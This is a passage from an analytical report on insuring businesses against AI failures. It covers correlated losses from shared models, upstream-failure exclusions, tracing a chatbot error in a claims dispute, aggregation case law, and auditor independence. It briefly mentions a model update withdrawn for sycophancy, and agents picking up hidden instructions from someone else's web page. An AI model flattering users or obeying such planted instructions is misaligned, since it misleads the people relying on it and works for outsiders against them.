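| Captive, member-owned insurer or mutual | Feasibility, since members pay routine losses and buy cover for extreme ones | Members' claims for defined AI incidents | Works best where members use AI in similar ways |
| Reinsurance pool | Independence and feasibility across many insurers | Total claims from a named developer's failure | Hard to decide who belongs |
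| Catastrophe bond | Moves extreme losses to investors | A measurable event, such as an outage | The event may not match the losses |
| Government backstop | Feasibility of the largest losses | Official certification and a minimum total loss | Highest moral hazard |

Only the second arrangement makes the losses less likely to coincide, while the others find someone else to pay for them. If ten insurers with the portfolio described above formed a reinsurance pool, a failure of the shared model would cost the pool about $5.05 billion, or $505 million per member, which is as much as each would have lost without the pool. The pool would help only if its members depended on different models, or if it brought in money from outside AI insurance.

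The two bad updates show why it is hard to choose a trigger for a catastrophe bond. A bond that paid whenever a developer withdrew an update would have paid in April 2025, whether or not any insured business had lost money. If the trigger had been an eight-hour outage, the bond would not have paid for the sycophantic model, because ChatGPT stayed online.

Leung and colleagues expect private arrangements to come well before a government programme. Besides captives and exclusions, they predict limits on the total that an insurer will pay for one developer's failure. If the insurer in the example set that limit at $100 million, it would need much less capital, because its loss from a shared failure couldn't exceed that amount. But a failure that hit all 500 clients would cause $500 million of losses, so each client would receive about $200,000 of its $1 million. A client couldn't know in advance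 how much cover it had, because the amount would depend on how many other clients used the same model.

Munich Re applies a less drastic version of the same idea in aiSure. It caps the payout under each performance guarantee, charges more as usage grows, and requires regular reports that could reveal a cluster of failures early. These measures limit the loss from each client but don't stop many clients from claiming at once.

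### What modellers and regulators have built

Property insurers estimate the cost of hurricanes before they happen. Firms such as Verisk and Moody's simulate thousands of possible storms, compare their paths with the addresses of insured buildings, and estimate the damage. An equivalent for AI would need a list of possible failures with their probabilities, a record of which policyholders depend on which models, and an estimate of what each failure would cost those policyholders.

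CyberCube had built part of the list by September 2026. Laux and colleagues sort AI losses into six families:

- legal exposure from a model's design, such as copyright claims over training data
- wrong or harmful output that a person then acts on
- bad decisions that an AI system carries out itself
- decisions that cause physical damage
- attacks that use AI or exploit it
- failures in the AI supply chain, including outages, corrupted models and withdrawals

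They expect the last family to produce some of the most widespread losses, potentially reaching every user of a model at once. They also provide a grid that sets the six families against eleven kinds of insurance. Each insurer fills it in by marking what its own policies cover, exclude or leave unclear. The framework gives no probabilities or loss estimates, so an insurer could use it to find gaps in its policies but not to calculate the 99.5th percentile of its losses.

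Records of which businesses depend on which models are also incomplete. Laux and colleagues explain that an external scan can show that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show what for. A law firm that uses it to tidy up meeting notes and a bank that lets it approve loans could look the same. Questionnaires can fill some of the gap, though the answers go out of date quickly. CyberCube thinks insurers will need to look inside consenting clients' systems more often.

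Insured companies also share dependencies other than the model. CyberCube's briefing for the first half of 2026, quoted by Artemis, lists chip-making equipment, chip factories, computing hardware, models and cloud services as places where disruption could affect many insured companies. It describes a future in which insurers would have to model explicitly how a disruption at one of these layers would spread across their clients. In November, the broker Aon warned that failures at major technology providers could cause systemic losses for insurers (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*).

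Regulators and Lloyd's seem to be further behind. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues were still urging Lloyd's, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority and the US Federal Insurance Office to commission AI catastrophe scenarios or encourage insurers to model them. A British parliamentary committee had made a similar request. Lloyd's could build on its work with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies on detailed scenarios for cyber catastrophes. The Federal Insurance Office already asks insurers that cover terrorism to model a particular attack each year, and it could choose one that involved AI.

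Before anyone builds a full risk model, insurers could ask each applicant which developer, model version and cloud company it relies on, and whether it has tested its backup. An insurer could then add up the policy limits for each AI model to find the most it could lose if that model failed for everyone. In the example, this is $500 million, and calculating it doesn't require estimating probabilities. Lloyd's could then add up its members' figures, since a concentration that looks modest to each member could be very large for the whole market. As of July, Trout and colleagues knew of nobody who systematically tracked how many agents depend on the same developers, cloud companies and tools.

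## Excluding upstream failures and tracing a loss to its cause

An insurer can refuse to cover a model's failure if it can't estimate how much it would lose when that failure affects hundreds of its clients. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers, for now, exclude losses from upstream failures such as hallucinations, outages and systemic defects in the model, because no downstream business can control them and one defect could affect thousands of policyholders. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, quoted by Leung and colleagues, similarly said that insurers may be able to absorb one client's very large AI loss but can't readily price a developer's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

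### What the exclusion leaves covered

The bank from the earlier examples would still have cover for its own mistakes, such as giving its customer service agent out-of-date documents, badly written instructions or too many permissions. It would have no cover if the model misread a correct document, and because the developer's contract caps what the bank can recover, the bank would bear nearly all of that loss.

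In return, cover would be much cheaper. In the earlier portfolio of 1,000 clients, excluding the shared failure would cut the premium from about $59,500 to about $5,700, though clients would give up half of their expected payouts.

Including hallucinations makes the exclusion very wide. A single invented answer in one bank's conversation doesn't cause losses to accumulate across policyholders, and it is among the losses that insurers most often say their AI policies cover. A business that bought AI insurance after reading about the Air Canada chatbot case could find that its policy excluded the same kind of mistake.

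Other exclusions, like W. R. Berkley's, go further and apply whatever caused the error. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a lawyer's presentation to Lloyd's underwriters, sets out an "absolute" exclusion that extends to promises "actually or allegedly made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent". The bank would have no cover for its agent's promises under that wording, whoever was at fault. The law firm Fenwick cites reports that some insurers are also excluding liability for the use of third-party AI tools. For a bank that rents its model, this could remove almost as much cover as the absolute exclusion.

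### When to exclude and when to price

Brundage and colleagues' case for audits suggests that insurers should price upstream risk instead of excluding it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which Miles Brundage also co-wrote, recommends the exclusion, but only until insurers can do better. Trout and colleagues think insurers can and should eventually cover systemic AI risks, with separate pricing and perhaps a separate pool.

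An audit can help an insurer judge how likely a model is to fail, but the size of a shared loss depends mostly on how many clients use that model. Excluding upstream failures is therefore reasonable for an insurer that has no audit of the relevant version, doesn't know which models its clients use, or has too many clients on one of them. But an insurer with 20 clients on an audited model, each with a $1 million limit, could lose at most $20 million. If it holds enough capital to survive that loss should the audit prove wrong, it would do better to charge for the risk than to exclude it.

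An insurer could also cover isolated model errors and exclude only mass failures, for example when the same fault affects more than 50 of its clients within a week. Mass failures are the ones that threaten its solvency, and they should be easier to trace. If that many businesses with different instructions and documents all start failing on the day of an update, the update is the likely cause, and one investigation can serve every claim. But as with a cap on the total payout for one developer's failure, a client couldn't know in advance how much cover it had.

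### A disputed claim

Suppose the bank's policy covers financial loss from its agent's wrong answers but excludes errors caused by the upstream model. A customer asks the agent for the latest time to send an international payment that will arrive the same day. The agent answers 5 p.m. The correct time is 2 p.m., so the payment arrives a day late and the customer loses a $40,000 deposit on machinery. The bank compensates the customer and claims on its policy.

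The adjuster investigating the loss for the insurer first has to decide what kind of claim it is. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, a law firm's client alert, notes that a hallucinated customer service reply can look like a professional error, false advertising, a consumer protection issue or a regulatory problem. Here the policy names wrong answers, which settles that question, so the adjuster can move on to the cause.

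Trout and colleagues outline the checks. The adjuster reads the log to see what the customer asked, what the agent replied and which model version it used. The adjuster then reruns the question on the bare model, without the bank's software around it. The rerun has to include the bank's page on payment times. Without it, the model can't know this bank's deadline, so a wrong answer wouldn't show whether the model caused the original error.

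The adjuster next checks the parts that the bank added. The bank may have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on the bank's own examples, and those examples may contain the wrong time. The agent also retrieves pages from the bank's document store before it answers. In the log, the adjuster finds that it retrieved both the current page and an old one that nobody had deleted, which gives a 5 p.m. deadline. Finally, the adjuster reads the bank's instructions, which tell the agent always to give a definite answer.

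The adjuster adds these parts back one at a time and asks the question 1,000 times at each stage. The results below are invented.

| What the adjuster runs | Wrong answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Bare model with the current page | 2 |
| The same, with the bank's fine-tuning | 2 |
| The same, with the old page as well | 28 |
| The same, with the bank's instructions (the full agent) | 40 |

The bare model accounts for only 2 of every 40 errors, so the bank's own work is the more likely cause and the insurer should pay. If the bare model had given 30 wrong answers when given the correct page, the model would have been the more likely cause and the exclusion would have applied.

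### Where the tracing fails

Models usually produce their answers partly at random, so these reruns can measure how often the agent errs, but not why it gave this customer this answer. When errors are rare, even 1,000 reruns may produce none, just as the bank's tests found none. Investigators could in principle look for the reason inside the model, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this will be practical soon. Researchers disagree about how reliable the tools for doing this are, and developers would have to give outsiders extensive access to their models.

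The model may also have changed or become unavailable by the time anyone investigates. Someone can sue a year after the conversation, and testing a newer version is little help in understanding the old one. Even a few weeks' delay can matter. Fable 5 had new guardrails when it returned after its withdrawal, so rerunning a June conversation at that point would not have tested the system the customer had used.

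Without logs, the adjuster has little evidence except the bank's own description of what happened. Even complete logs from the bank may not be enough, because an agent can pick up hidden instructions from someone else's web page, which the owner may change or delete before the adjuster sees it.

The hardest cases are errors that need both the model and the application. Suppose the adjuster deletes the old page and the full agent's errors drop from 40 in 1,000 to 3. The adjuster then restores the page, swaps in another developer's model, and again gets 3 errors, because that model uses the newer page when the two conflict. The first test implies that the bank's old page caused 37 of the 40 errors, and the second implies that the original model caused 37 of the same 40. Both results are correct, because most of the errors happen only when a weak model is combined with a badly kept document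 store. The remaining dispute is about how to read the contract, so more testing wouldn't resolve it.

### Who has to prove the cause

A policyholder generally has to show that its loss falls within the policy, and the insurer then has to show that an exclusion applies. The Texas Insurance Code sets out the insurer's burden, as the law firm Fletcher Farley explains. English law is similar. The policyholder must prove that a covered cause was probably the proximate, or legally decisive, cause of the loss, and the insurer must prove that another cause was more probable (DLA Piper, 2024). The burden can return to the policyholder if the exclusion has an exception. In *Aydin Corp. v. First State Ins. Co* (1998), the California Supreme Court required the policyholder to prove that its pollution was "sudden and accidental" and so fell within the exception to a general pollution exclusion.

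An insurer relying on an upstream exclusion would therefore usually lose when the evidence was missing or evenly balanced. This puts the insurer at a disadvantage because the bank has the logs and the developer has the model.

Courts apply different rules when a covered cause and an excluded cause together produce a loss. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes two from property insurance. Under concurrent causation, the insurer pays if the covered cause contributed to the loss, and some courts have required only a minor contribution. Under efficient proximate cause, the insurer pays only if the covered cause was the main one, which set the others in motion. The bank would win under the first rule and might win under the second, since the old page was there before the model read it. But insurers can write an exclusion that applies regardless of what else contributed to the loss, and the bank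 would then probably lose.

The rules on proof can be just as unsettled. Adjusters International's *Concurrent Causation* describes an approach in which the insurer must show that an excluded cause contributed to the loss, the policyholder must show that a covered cause also contributed, and the insurer must then show that the covered cause contributed little. McBride and Gravely (2023) report three decades of conflicting decisions in Texas, despite the statute, on who must prove what part an excluded cause played.

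The wording of the exclusion could matter more than any of the tests. According to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026), courts read "arising out of" to require only a causal connection. Every answer the bank's agent gives comes from the upstream model, so an exclusion for losses "arising out of" that model could remove nearly all of the bank's cover. Policyholder Pulse, a law blog that takes the policyholder's side, argues that courts read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer, even "absolute" ones. An insurer that wants to exclude only upstream failures should avoid this dispute by writing the exclusion to apply only when a defect in the model is the main cause of the loss.

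Trout and colleagues acknowledge that without good logs and controls, an upstream exclusion just moves uncertainty from the policy's wording to the claims process. For example, the bank's expected loss was $80,000 a year. If half of that comes from upstream failures, an insurer that could always prove the cause would expect to pay $40,000. An insurer that could prove only half of the upstream cases would expect to pay $60,000, so a premium based on $40,000 would be far too low. The insurer now has to estimate how often it can prove an upstream cause instead of how often the model fails, and it has no better data for that estimate.

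Investigations also cost money. Under the same assumptions, the insurer has a one in four chance of avoiding payment on a claim, so investigating a $40,000 claim saves it $10,000 on average. If a forensic expert charges more than that, the insurer is better off paying the claim. Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify a full investigation.

A performance guarantee avoids most of this dispute. Michael Giuliano of the broker McGill and Partners, quoted by the risk managers' association GARP (2025), describes a warranty that pays when a chatbot "operates outside its defined parameters and causes financial loss". The bank would have to show that the answer was wrong and cost money, but not which company's work caused the error. The insurer would be covering upstream risk again and would have to charge for it or cap it.

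### One claim or 200

Suppose the old page stayed in the document store for three months, and 200 customers each lost $40,000, for a total of $8 million. The policy's payout depends on how many claims these losses count as. An aggregation clause sets out when several losses count as one in applying the deductible (the part of each claim that the policyholder pays) and the limit.

The table compares two policies. Both also have a total limit of $10 million a year.

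| | Policy A: $50,000 deductible and $5 million limit per claim | Policy B: $10,000 deductible and $1 million limit per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 200 separate claims | Insurer pays nothing | Insurer pays $6 million |
| One claim | Insurer pays $5 million | Insurer pays $1 million |

Under policy A, each $40,000 loss is smaller than the deductible, so the bank gets nothing unless it can combine them. Under policy B, the bank recovers $30,000 on each separate claim, but a single combined claim would be capped at the $1 million limit. The bank would want one claim under policy A and 200 under policy B, and its insurer would want the opposite.

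Lloyds TSB, a British bank, lost a dispute of this kind in 2003. It had sold private pensions without giving customers proper advice, and faced about 22,000 claims, according to Insurance Post's *Mis-selling claim hit by aggregation failure*. The claims totalled about £125 million, but none exceeded £35,000, and the deductible was £1 million per claim. The policy treated claims as one if they resulted from a "single act or omission (or related series of acts or omissions)". CMS's *House of Lords overturn Court of Appeal decision on aggregation* says that two lower courts let the bank combine the claims, but the House of Lords ruled unanimously that each came from a separate failure to give proper advice, which left every claim below the deductible.

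In *Spire Healthcare Limited v Royal & Sun Alliance Insurance Limited* (2022), the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result because the policy's wording was broader. About 750 former patients had made claims over the surgeon Ian Paterson, who had left some cancer operations incomplete and performed other operations that patients didn't need. The hospital company's policy paid up to £10 million for all claims from "one source or original cause", and £20 million overall. The company argued that the two kinds of operation were separate causes. The court held that Paterson's disregard for patients was the single cause of all the claims, so the insurer owed £10 million instead of £20 million.

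The agent's 200 answers could count as 200 separate acts under the wording in the Lloyds case, but under the Spire wording the old page would probably be their one original cause. If the model had guessed wrong 200 times, a court might compare it to a single surgeon who keeps making mistakes. But the Spire judgment also cites an earlier case in which several underwriters shared a misunderstanding and the judge treated each person's error as a separate cause. The bank might therefore have two claims if it ran models from two developers and both made the same mistake.

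Trout and colleagues suggest that policies settle such questions in advance, for instance by stating whether similar hallucinations from one bad dataset count as a single loss. The traditional tests of whether losses happened close together in time and place don't suit 200 online conversations over three months. Lyons gives a factory example of the same problem, in which a badly calibrated AI vision system passes an entire defective production run, turning one bad unit into thousands of identical claims.

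The cause an insurer argues for can also affect whether the exclusion applies. Under policy B, the insurer could cut its payment from $6 million to $1 million by blaming everything on the old page. But that page belonged to the bank, so the insurer would give up its argument that the upstream model caused the loss.

Reinsurance can add another mismatch, because reinsurers also use deductibles, limits and aggregation clauses, as *Reinsurance and the Law of Aggregation* explains. Suppose the insurer pays 200 separate claims under policy B, totaling $6 million, and its reinsurance covers the part of each loss above $1 million. The insurer bears the full $6 million if the reinsurance contract also treats the claims as separate, but the reinsurer pays $5 million if the contract combines them into one loss.

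### The records an insurer would need

An insurer can enforce an upstream exclusion only if someone kept evidence of what caused the loss. Trout and colleagues want standards and underwriting requirements to make policyholders keep most of the records that the table below lists as held by the bank. The bank would have to get the developer's records through its contract with the developer.

| Record | Who holds it | What it would help to settle |
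|---|---|---|
| Full text of each question and answer, with the time | Bank | What the agent told the customer |
| Model version and settings | Bank and developer | Which model to rerun |
| Dated copies of the bank's instructions and filters | Bank | Whether they pushed the model towards a wrong answer |
| Every document the agent retrieved, as it read at the time | Bank | Whether the model misread a correct source or repeated a wrong one |
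| Tool calls and human approvals | Bank | Whether another system or a person contributed |
| Fine-tuning data and where it came from | Bank | Whether the bank taught the model the error |
| Test results and near misses from before the loss | Bank | Whether the bank knew about the problem |
| Dates and descriptions of model and safeguard changes | Developer | Whether an update came just before the errors |
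| Access to the old model version for reruns | Developer | How often the bare model makes the same error |

Insurers would be starting with little information. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's, found in a 2025 survey that insurers were remote from their clients' use of AI and collected little data on it during underwriting.

The bank would have to keep these records for as long as customers can bring claims, which could be years. Conversations contain personal data, so the policy should state how long the bank must keep them and who may read them. Keeping old models available may be harder, because a bank has little power to make a frontier developer preserve a version that nobody else uses. A group of large insurers might persuade the developer to keep one for investigators.

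The policy also needs a rule for missing records. If the insurer must prove the exclusion and the bank has lost the logs, the bank could gain from its own poor record-keeping. The insurer could make keeping the logs a condition of cover, or require a bank without them to prove that the error was its own. Either would be unfair if the developer had retired the model and the bank had kept everything it could. For those cases, the policy could set a fixed share, such as half, that the insurer pays of any loss whose cause nobody can establish. The bank would know what its cover was worth, and the insurer could include the cost in the premium.

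## Why risk information is withheld or unreliable

Many of the records insurers need are kept private. Developers worry about how competitors, criminals and plaintiffs might use them, and insurers don't share their claims data with each other. Auditors could check developers' records and pass on what matters, but they often depend on developers for money or goodwill.

### What developers stand to lose

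Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. An audit that lists the ways to copy a model's weights, for example, would help a thief. A rival that learned which training method produced a jump in performance could copy it without paying for the failed experiments. Brundage and colleagues expect private information to matter more over time, partly because developers may keep some of their most dangerous models for internal use.

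Such secrets may not be safe with an insurer. In March 2021 hackers locked the US insurer CNA, a large seller of cyber policies, out of its network, and CNA reportedly paid them $40 million. An insurer may also cover several competing developers.

Litigation is a third worry. In the United States, plaintiffs can demand relevant documents from the company they sue, and the company's lawyers can't always withhold an outside expert's report. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach, although the bank's lawyers had overseen the work. If an audit found a faulty safeguard and someone was later hurt, the report could help prove that the developer knew about the fault.

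Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of a lawsuit that would cost $200 million, or $500 million if an audit report shows that the developer knew of the danger. If it commissions the audit and changes nothing, its expected cost rises from $20 million to $50 million. If it fixes the problem and the chance of a lawsuit falls to 3 percent, its expected cost drops to $15 million, even if the lawsuit would still cost $500 million because of the report. An audit is therefore a legal danger mainly to a developer that won't act on it. A developer that does act can also use the audit in court as evidence that it took reasonable care.

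Insurance law discourages concealment because an insurer may be able to cancel a policy from the start and refuse every claim if the applicant hid an important fact. But a developer can't hide a risk it never discovered, so this rule gives it another reason not to look for risks.

### An assessment with most of the evidence removed

An insurer could miss the kind of inside information METR gathered for its November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

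Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. An insurer's one-year policy could therefore cover as much progress as used to take 16 months, or as much as used to take three years. The published benchmark analysis doesn't narrow this range much. Its main estimate is 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives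 1.4. METR's judgment also drew on evidence that an insurer can't examine. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes METR's remark that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

Brinsa also compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup just below twofold. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

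The difference between the public and private versions could matter to an insurer whose policy let it reconsider the terms once AI had doubled the pace of research. The insurer would conclude from the public version that this had not happened yet, but if it saw the private one, it would probably open talks with the developer at once.

Public launch dates can also mislead an insurer, because a developer's employees may use a model before its release. METR learned when unreleased models became available to most Anthropic employees. A model can break into an outside system or leak data from the day employees get access, so an insurer that counted exposure from the public launch would start too late.

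Even full access wouldn't have given the insurer a precise answer. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. An underwriter who saw only those polls might have been worse informed than one who read METR's published conclusion.

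On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full assessment. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title, asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

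Unlike the committee, an insurer can refuse to sell a policy. This gives it leverage only if the developer badly needs the policy, and Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, could do without $300 million of cover.

### Auditors who depend on developers

Philanthropy and payments from developers fund most of the organisations that assess AI today, according to Brundage and colleagues. They warn that an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still hope the developer will hire it again. In other professions, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees can count as a threat to its independence. A firm that charged five frontier developers the same amount for audits, and did no other work, would get 20 percent of its fees from each.

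An auditor that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. An accountant with strong social ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has disclosed, in a statement Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have such ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

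These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its recent record doesn't look lenient. In October, METR published serious criticism of Anthropic's August risk report, five days after the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's statement on evaluators says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

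The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a 2013 paper by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. It examines the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and send the results to the regulator.

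The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned 240 to continue as before and 233 to a new system with several changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

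Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit.

The new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Plants also reduced their pollution, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters cut the most.

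An insurer would have learned almost nothing from a pass under the old system. If the 7 percent of plants that failed were all over the limit, so were 52 of every 93 plants that passed, or 56 percent, compared with 59 percent of all plants. If false passes fell by 80 percent, only about 20 percent of the plants that passed would be over the limit, and the insurer could reasonably offer a discount for a pass.

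The experiment suggests that someone other than the AI developer should choose the auditor and set its fee, and that a second team should repeat some of the tests. It can't show which of these changes matters most, because the plants in the new system got all of them together. Repeating tests would probably be the easiest change to adopt for AI. A second auditor could rerun a tenth of the customer service conversations in an evaluation and compare the failure counts.

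Other parts would be harder to copy. Nobody can remeasure the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe the way an engineer can remeasure the dust in a chimney. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random. There are only a few qualified AI auditors, so random assignment might send a specialist in biological weapons to examine a developer's network security.

Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources of payment for audits. They don't choose one, but think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues for insurers because they lose money if an audit understates the risk. But an insurer also gains if an audit provides grounds for refusing a claim, so a developer might be less open with an auditor its insurer had hired.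 An auditor who was paid from a neutral fund and reported to both sides would avoid some of that suspicion.

### Who is making the case for audits

The two main papers arguing that audits can support AI insurance are not independent of each other, because 11 of the 37 people who wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. The table shows some of their employers and what those organisations could gain.

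| Organisation | Authors of *Frontier AI Auditing* | Authors of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* | Interest in the proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | 2 | 4 | Sells AI insurance and runs the AIUC-1 standard |
| AVERI | 5 | 4 | Promotes frontier AI auditing |
| METR | 3 | 0 | Assesses frontier developers |
| QBE and Generali | 0 | 5 | Sell insurance |
| Aon and Tysers | 0 | 5 | Arrange insurance for clients |
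| Fathom | 1 | 1 | Promotes licensed verification organisations |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0 | 2 | Could face audits and need cover |

Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works at AVERI, a nonprofit research institute. Weil contributed to both papers and now argues for compulsory insurance.

Both papers state that contributors need not agree with everything in them, and some clearly disagree with each other. In an essay, Weil attacks the kind of legislation that Fathom supports. The contributors' interests don't make their arguments wrong, but agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be. Forecasts that would help sell the product warrant the most caution, such as the prediction by Trout and colleagues that limits could reach billions of dollars by 2030.

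### Claims data that insurers keep to themselves

Once insurers have handled AI claims, each has a commercial reason to keep the details private. An insurer that knows which AI agents cause losses can undercut its rivals on cover for the safe ones and leave those rivals to insure the rest.

Cyber insurers had this problem for years. They didn't pool incident data, struggled to agree on which security controls to require, and wrote policies that buyers found hard to compare. In the 2010s, governments began to require incident reports from critical industries and set up bodies for sharing threat information, with some legal protection for companies that took part. In 2020 and 2021, a surge in ransomware attacks drove premiums up sharply. Trout and colleagues think insurers might have reduced the impact if they had agreed earlier to require controls such as multi-factor authentication (a second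 proof of identity at login).

Several large insurers formed CyberAcuView in 2021 to combine their data and share the analysis, more than twenty years after companies began selling cyber insurance. The market is still small. Annual premiums total about $16 billion worldwide, and insurers pass half of that on to reinsurers. Among businesses that have cyber insurance, it covers only 28 percent of losses in the average breach. Trout and colleagues blame this partly on poor coordination. That seems right, but fear of one attack hitting many clients would have kept coverage limits low even if insurers had shared data on every claim.

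AI data may lose its value faster than cyber data. Trout and colleagues put the cycle of developing, deploying and learning from an AI agent at about eight months, compared with about ten years for a car. Suppose ten insurers each receive 15 claims a year from agents running on one model, and the developer replaces the model after eight months. Each insurer will have ten claims, so the true claim rate could plausibly be anywhere from half to nearly twice the rate it observed. If the insurers pool their claims, they will have 100, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 percent. If the model never changed, one insurer could collect 100 claims in under seven years without sharing data, but because AI models are replaced so often, those claims would describe several different models.

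Trout and colleagues add that AI data is often less sensitive than cyber data. A list of unpatched computers could help an attacker, but a model's hallucination rate usually couldn't, and it doesn't identify any customers. A developer might still object to insurers sharing a failure rate that made its model look worse than a rival's.

A large insurer may also see little benefit in sharing its data. If it had 60 of the 100 claims, it could already estimate the rate to within about 25 percent, and joining the pool would improve that only to 20 percent. An insurer with five claims would go from a rough guess to the same precision. Reinsurers could make sharing more worthwhile by offering better terms to insurers that contribute data.

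### What US antitrust law permits

Competition law hinders the sharing of data on past losses less than insurers sometimes suggest. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the business of insurance from federal antitrust law to the extent that states regulate it, except for boycotts, coercion and intimidation. Congress removed most of this protection from health insurers in 2021. Property and liability insurers have long sent claims data to ISO, which calculates average losses. Each insurer then adds its own expenses and profit to set a price. A similar pool of AI claims data would probably be lawful, though state antitrust laws also apply.

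Agreeing on policy terms is legally riskier. In 1988 a group of states began suing insurers, reinsurers and ISO, alleging that they had conspired to cut back standard liability cover, including for pollution. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court let claims of an illegal boycott go ahead. It said insurers engage in a boycott when they refuse unrelated business to force others to accept certain terms, not when they merely seek those terms together.

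Trout and colleagues suggest that reinsurers, industry bodies and regulators should lead the coordination, rather than competing insurers. Having reinsurers and industry bodies lead doesn't remove the legal risk, since both were among the defendants in the Hartford case. Reinsurers could share AI loss data and publish a template exclusion for upstream failures. They would face much more legal risk if they jointly refused to reinsure an insurer's hurricane policies until it adopted that exclusion.

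Frontier developers can't use the McCarran-Ferguson exemption to exchange information with each other, because they are not in the business of insurance. Each could instead report separately to an auditor or insurer, which is another reason to involve one.

### Sharing secrets with an insurer

Companies planning a merger often need to study each other's secrets before they know whether the deal will go ahead. They use a "clean team", a small group that reads the documents under tight restrictions and takes no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict. An insurer could similarly have experts read the evidence on the developer's premises and give the underwriters only a grade and a few figures. Several insurers covering the same developer could share one team.

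Software could also protect some secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets an evaluator run private tests on a private model without either side seeing the other's material. So far they have used it only on small systems outside normal operation.

A clean team that keeps no copies leaves fewer documents for hackers to steal and plaintiffs to demand. But if the insurer later refuses a claim, alleging that the developer hid a problem, neither side may be able to prove what the team saw. An independent custodian could hold a sealed copy for such disputes, though a court might order its release.

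Secrecy also slows the development of better tests. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgments that outsiders can't examine. If METR's evidence stays private, other researchers can't find the mistakes in its analysis or build on the parts that work. Confidential sharing is therefore better suited to pricing one developer's policy than to working out how to measure risk.

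Insurers could charge more when a developer withholds evidence, which Weil compares to a tax on opacity. Suppose an insurer offers $300 million of cover and thinks the annual chance of a full loss is between 0.5 and 3 percent. Without better evidence, it might charge for the top of that range, or $9 million a year. If it reviewed private test records and concluded that the chance was no more than 1 percent, the charge would fall to $3 million. A developer might show how it tests its safeguards to save $6 million a year, but it won't reveal a new training method that it expects to earn billions from.

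### Licensing and overseeing auditors

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to set standards for auditors of listed companies and inspect their work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, as in the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and withdraw accreditation from auditors whose work was poor. It would have several sources of funding and many board members from outside AI and auditing, to limit the industry's influence.

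An overseer would have trouble finding staff. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time at organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Hiring 50 of them would leave noticeably fewer people to carry out audits.

Another approach is for governments to license private verification organisations, which would then compete to certify developers. Weil describes where these proposals stood on July 29, 2026:

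| Place | Proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
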